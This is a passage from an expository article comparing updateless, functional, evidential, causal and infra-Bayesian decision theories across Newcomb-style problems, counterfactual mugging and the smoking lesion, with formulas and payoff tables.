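This first version chose the output for each input separately. Dai had expected good outputs to add up to a good policy, but a passage quoted in *UDT1.01* describes an apparent counterexample he found later. The approach can fail when the outputs for different inputs must be coordinated. Suppose two copies of S, given inputs 1 and 2, win a prize only if they press different buttons. Either assignment of buttons would work, but a copy that considers only its own input can't tell which assignment the other is using.

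The revised version therefore chooses a complete policy before looking at the input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where f is a policy, the sum runs over the possible histories E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the f with the highest value and returns whatever it prescribes for the input. M has the same job as the map ν in a policy-dependent problem, so when the agent knows ν, maximising EU is exactly the standard that defines an optimal policy.

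### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the evidential, causal and functional theories in a common notation. Let V be the utility of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and a an action. The agent picks the a that maximises

- evidential: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- causal: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

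The operator "do" sets a variable from outside and recalculates only the variables that depend on it in the dependency graph G. P is the agent's probability distribution. A causal agent intervenes on its physical act, while a functional agent intervenes on the output of its decision algorithm, which is a mathematical fact.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a predictor to a second calculator. If two calculators on opposite sides of the world both compute 6288 + 1048, neither affects the other's display, but both displays depend on the same sum. Similarly, an agent and an accurate model of it both depend on what the agent's algorithm returns.

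The smoking lesion problem tests whether a theory distinguishes this dependence from mere correlation. In the problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on its algorithm's output. It still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction does depend on that output.

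A functional agent uses the observation x to identify which output to consider, but doesn't condition on x. When it sees a full box in transparent Newcomb, it still takes into account the possibility that the box could have been empty. The formula selects a single action, though Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects policies. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares call FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory.

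MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate updatelessness from the way an agent relates its choice to outcomes. Their graphs contain one variable for the agent's decision and another for the rule that produces it. An updateless agent chooses the rule without conditioning on its observations. It can relate the rule to outcomes by conditioning, by physical causation or by what they call logical causation. This gives three updateless theories, and FDT is the one that uses logical causation.

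All three one-box in both the opaque and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code, the updateless causal agent defects because physically changing its own policy would not change the twin's, while the other two cooperate.

### What each theory recommends

The table gives the action each theory recommends in the situation described. The IBDT column is for sets of environments with hard-coded policies.

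| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Updateless and functional | IBDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Death in Damascus, cheap coin on offer | decline the coin | buy the coin | buy the coin | buy the coin |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |
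| Transparent Newcomb, empty-box rule, Box B empty | both boxes | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent Newcomb, full-box rule, Box B full | both boxes | both boxes | one box | tie |
| The same with a noisy Omega, over many episodes | both boxes | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, safely in town | refuse | refuse | pay | tie |

A causal agent declines the coin in Death in Damascus because, whatever it believes about where Death is waiting, one of the cities gives it at least a 50% chance of survival for free. The evidential entries for the transparent boxes assume that Omega has some small chance of error. With a perfect Omega, some combinations of observation and action have probability zero, which makes the evidential formula undefined.

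If the state of the world includes the agent's policy, the two ties disappear and IBDT recommends one-boxing and paying. Hard-coding also fails in a single episode of the employer and lost wallet problem, where an updateless agent would take the training course but the infra-Bayesian agent skips it.

### The evidential objection

One reader of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that its treatment of Newcomb's problem looked like evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where Omega is wrong. A defender agreed about Newcomb's problem but replied that the two theories differ in counterfactual mugging. An evidential agent updates on heads and keeps its $100, while an infra-Bayesian agent pays.

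The reply works against ordinary evidential decision theory but not against the updateless version that MacDermott and colleagues describe. Before the toss, an agent that conditions on having the policy of paying expects to gain $4,950, and one that conditions on refusing expects to gain nothing, so the updateless evidential agent pays too. Soares's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *New paper* (2017) that the changes that get evidential agents to smoke in the lesion problem don't get them to refuse in XOR blackmail. The updateless evidential agent does refuse, because refusing is the better policy before any letter arrives.

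An updateless evidential agent would also make every choice listed in the table's "updateless and functional" column. In the two rows with ties, it does better than IBDT with hard-coded policies. The objection even makes IBDT look better than it is in those rows, because the infra-Bayesian agent keeps mistaken predictions in its set instead of giving them zero credence. It relies on the value of a contradiction to make them harmless, which fails when the agent never gets the chance to contradict them. If the policy is part of the state and the agent knows ν, each policy leaves exactly one distribution, and IBDT and updateless evidential decision theory become the same calculation.

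The theories also differ in what an agent must believe about itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent certain that it will two-box can't condition on one-boxing, so it two-boxes. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have this difficulty.

An infra-Bayesian agent can still mistake a correlation for a consequence. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1 million. The chance of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. They don't apply infra-Bayesianism to the problem, but the calculation is short. Suppose the agent's set contains one distribution in which it certainly smokes and another in which it certainly refrains.

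| Chance of the lesion if the agent smokes, if it refrains | Value of smoking | Value of refraining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | $109,000 | $892,000 | refrain |
| 50%, 50% | $501,000 | $500,000 | smoke |

Conditioning on either action turns the other distribution into a contradiction, so the worst case is the value shown. A modeller might write down the top row after seeing that smokers often have the lesion, and the agent would then make the evidential mistake. In the bottom row, the modeller has recognised that the agent's choice doesn't affect the lesion. IBDT doesn't favour either description.

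MacDermott and colleagues are not very concerned about this kind of case. They note that philosophers question whether the smoking lesion is well defined, since an agent that knows its own urge to smoke may learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking. They also think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. If they are right, IBDT's resemblance to that theory is not a serious objection to it.

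### IBDT as an approximation to functional decision theory

Gelb describes IBDT as an approximation to FDT, with the advantage that it is defined well enough to run as code. The difficulty with FDT is that its agent must ask what would follow if its algorithm returned an output that it doesn't return. An algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so the agent is reasoning from an impossible premise, such as 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,000. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of them as FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

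They avoid the problem by making the graph G an input. Given a graph that shows how everything depends on the algorithm's output, the agent can apply the same "do" operator as a causal agent. But they have no general method for finding the graph, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. MacDermott and colleagues make the same criticism, arguing that experiments can reveal physical causes but nobody has said how an agent could discover logical ones, even in principle.

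Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks the problem is less serious. Most people don't know which algorithm they follow, so when they ask what would happen if their algorithm recommended one-boxing, they can imagine having a different algorithm, which is possible. Counterpossibles arise only if the agent is certain which function it computes and would remain certain under the supposition. Such certainty is rare in humans, but an artificial agent that can read its own source code may have it. Kocurek argues that even then there are workable accounts of counterpossibles, though how best to choose among them is unsettled.

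IBDT avoids the impossible premise because the agent never supposes that its own algorithm returns something else. It evaluates each policy against the hard-coded predictions, and the contradiction rule determines what follows if the agent actually takes an action that differs from one of them. A program can simulate each environment.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar approach and thought it gained nothing. They imagine an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different decision function f. In Newcomb's problem, the agent must also imagine every predictor responding as if the agent used f, and it needs a way to work out what those predictors would do. The infra-Bayesian agent gets this information from ν, which the modeller has to supply and which therefore has the same role as the graph G.

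In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on how the modeller represents the twin. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both players get $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If the modeller makes the twin's action follow the hard-coded policy, the agent cooperates and gets $1 million. If the modeller instead treats the twin as a stranger about whom the agent knows nothing, the worst case is $0 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting, so the agent defects. A functional decision theory agent has the same problem if the modeller gives it a graph without an arrow from its algorithm to the twin.

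Being able to run as code is therefore less of an advantage for IBDT than it may seem, because FDT can also be run on a finite graph. Yudkowsky and Soares do the calculation by hand for Newcomb's problem. The 2026 infra-Bayesian program also had its predictor's payoffs and accuracy built in. IBDT has a clearer advantage in learning. It defines regret and has theorems about when an agent can learn which hypothesis is true, so one can at least state what it would mean to learn how a predictor responds. FDT has no comparable account of how an agent would learn the graph G.

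### Worst-case choice and choice with a prior

Appel and Kosoy proved that infra-Bayesian agents can make the updateless choice in a single known environment. With several environments, UDT averages over them using prior probabilities, whereas IBDT takes the minimum over those the agent has put in the same set. Their recommendations can therefore differ even when the agents agree about how the predictor works.

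In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, if the predictor predicts one-boxing, one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 11. If it predicts two-boxing, one-boxing yields 0 and two-boxing yields 1. The comparison below is not in their paper. It keeps their payoffs and predictor but assumes the agent knows only that the predictor's accuracy α lies between 0.5 and 1. As before, p is the agent's probability of one-boxing.

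The expected reward is 6 − p when α = 0.5, where the predictor is guessing, and 1 + 9p when α = 1. It is linear in α between these values, so the worst case is always at α = 0.5 or α = 1. The lower of the two rewards is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.5.

| Policy | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Worst case | Average, uniform prior on α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
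| One-box half the time | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always two-box | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

The worst-case agent one-boxes half the time and secures 5.5 whatever the accuracy. An updateless agent with a uniform prior always one-boxes and expects 7.5. Under that prior, the worst-case agent gives up 2 on average to raise its guaranteed reward by 0.5. Always one-boxing is also optimal under any other prior with an average accuracy above 0.55. An infra-Bayesian agent that couldn't randomise would always one-box too, because one-boxing guarantees 5 and two-boxing guarantees only 1.

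Doubt about a predictor's honesty makes a larger difference. Suppose the agent in counterfactual mugging suspects that Omega might never pay out. If the honest and dishonest versions are in the same set, an agent that pays loses, in the worst case, $100 after heads and gets nothing after tails, an average loss of $50. Refusing costs nothing, so the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. An updateless agent that assigns probability h to Omega being honest expects 5,000h − 50 dollars from paying, so it pays if h is above 1%. The infra-Bayesian agent in the table pays only because the problem stipulates that Omega is honest.

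An infra-Bayesian agent can reach the updateless answer in both examples by treating each accuracy, or each version of Omega, as a separate hypothesis with a prior weight. But this requires the probabilities that the use of sets was meant to avoid. If the agent has no basis for those probabilities, the updateless agent's 7.5 is an average with arbitrary weights.

### Whether updateless choice is rational

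A causal decision theorist can accept all these calculations and still think that paying the mugger after heads is a mistake, because the coin has landed, the $10,000 is out of reach, and the agent gets nothing for the $100. Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, similarly finds FDT's advice on transparent boxes highly counterintuitive, because the agent can see both the million and the thousand, and taking only the million is "leaving money on the table".

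MacAskill opens *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by noting that many people in the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong, take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. Their first argument is that causal and evidential agents would both commit to one-boxing if they had advance notice, and if it is rational to make that commitment, it is rational to act as if one had made it. Their second is that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing Box B, though a rational agent should never expect information to make it worse off. Their third is that Box B nearly always contains the million for agents that one-box and is nearly always empty for agents that two-box.

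Some causal theorists, including James Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept the inconsistency in the argument about commitment. They hold that it can be rational to bind oneself beforehand, and also to take both boxes afterwards if one failed to do so. A LessWrong reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a practical danger for AI. A system that disagrees with its own later choices has an incentive to modify itself, and such modification is risky. That is a reason to build systems with consistent plans, but a critic can accept it and still deny that paying later is rational. People sometimes have good reason to make themselves irrational, for instance to make a threat credible.

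The two sides disagree most sharply over whether one-boxers' greater wealth shows that they are rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, one-boxers choose irrationally, but almost all of them still end up with a million because of how the problem is set up. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Omega responds only to what agents choose, and that anyone can choose to take one box. They say that calling one-boxers irrational assumes the point in dispute. But calling them rational because they are rich also assumes it, unless both sides first agree on how to compare one-boxers with two-boxers. A two-boxer facing a full box would make the comparison with a one-boxer facing the same full box, who would get $1,000 less.

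Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that people on both sides, such as Joyce on one and Levinstein and Soares on the other, claim better results for their theory without defining a measure of performance. Sjölander proposes imagining an intervention, such as an education programme, that makes a whole population follow a given theory, and comparing average utility. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one, in which agents maximise a model of their own counterfactual utility instead of a population average.

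Such a measure requires specifying when the intervention happens. If people are taught to one-box before Omega makes its prediction, Omega fills their boxes, but if they are taught afterwards, each of them loses $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make a similar point about choosing the policy that is best in advance. If the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent asked at any time after its birth would still plan to two-box. "Best in advance" is therefore well defined only once one specifies the point in time and the kind of dependence.

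Infra-Bayesian results assume, without argument, that a policy should be judged by its expected score under ν, which lets the prediction vary with the policy. A causal theorist who would rather hold the prediction fixed will accept only that IBDT is optimal in Newcomb's problem by that standard.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends two-boxing through a series of realistic problems that runs from a version of the smoking lesion to the standard Newcomb problem. In the last problem before the standard version, the prediction is the same for all participants. The paper recommends smoking or taking both boxes throughout, and challenges anyone who disagrees to say where in the series the answer changes. An infra-Bayesian modeller can reply that it changes when the prediction starts to depend on the individual participant's policy. As long as the shared prediction would be the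 same whatever one participant's policy was, ν doesn't vary with that policy, and IBDT also recommends taking both boxes. It is harder to say whether a realistic predictor, working from ordinary evidence about a person, tracks the policy or only something correlated with it, and the modeller has to decide.

Causal decision theory can sometimes recommend one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues develop the suggestion that an agent facing Omega might be a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. If the agent gives this a probability of one half, one-boxing has a 50% chance of causing Omega to add $1 million and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, so its causal expected value is $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing. The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. An agent that sees heads might be the one Omega simulates after tails, in which case paying earns $10,000. At even odds, paying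 is worth $4,950 more than refusing, the same as before the toss.

Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach can be made to work for a wide class of problems, those in which the behaviour of predictors and copies varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. In these problems, there are beliefs about who and where one is under which causal decision theory permits every policy that was best in advance, though it may permit other policies too. They also show that when the dependence is discontinuous, some problems have no reasonable beliefs with this property. The approach also requires the agent to doubt whether it is the real one, so an agent certain that it isn't a simulation will still refuse the mugger.

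*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests keeping the updateless recommendations but no longer presenting them as a theory of rational decision. An agent that pays is cooperating with its past self, as a person might keep a promise that no longer benefits them. The infra-Bayesian update fits this description well, because an agent that saw no reason to follow its earlier plan could drop the value that b carries over from other branches.
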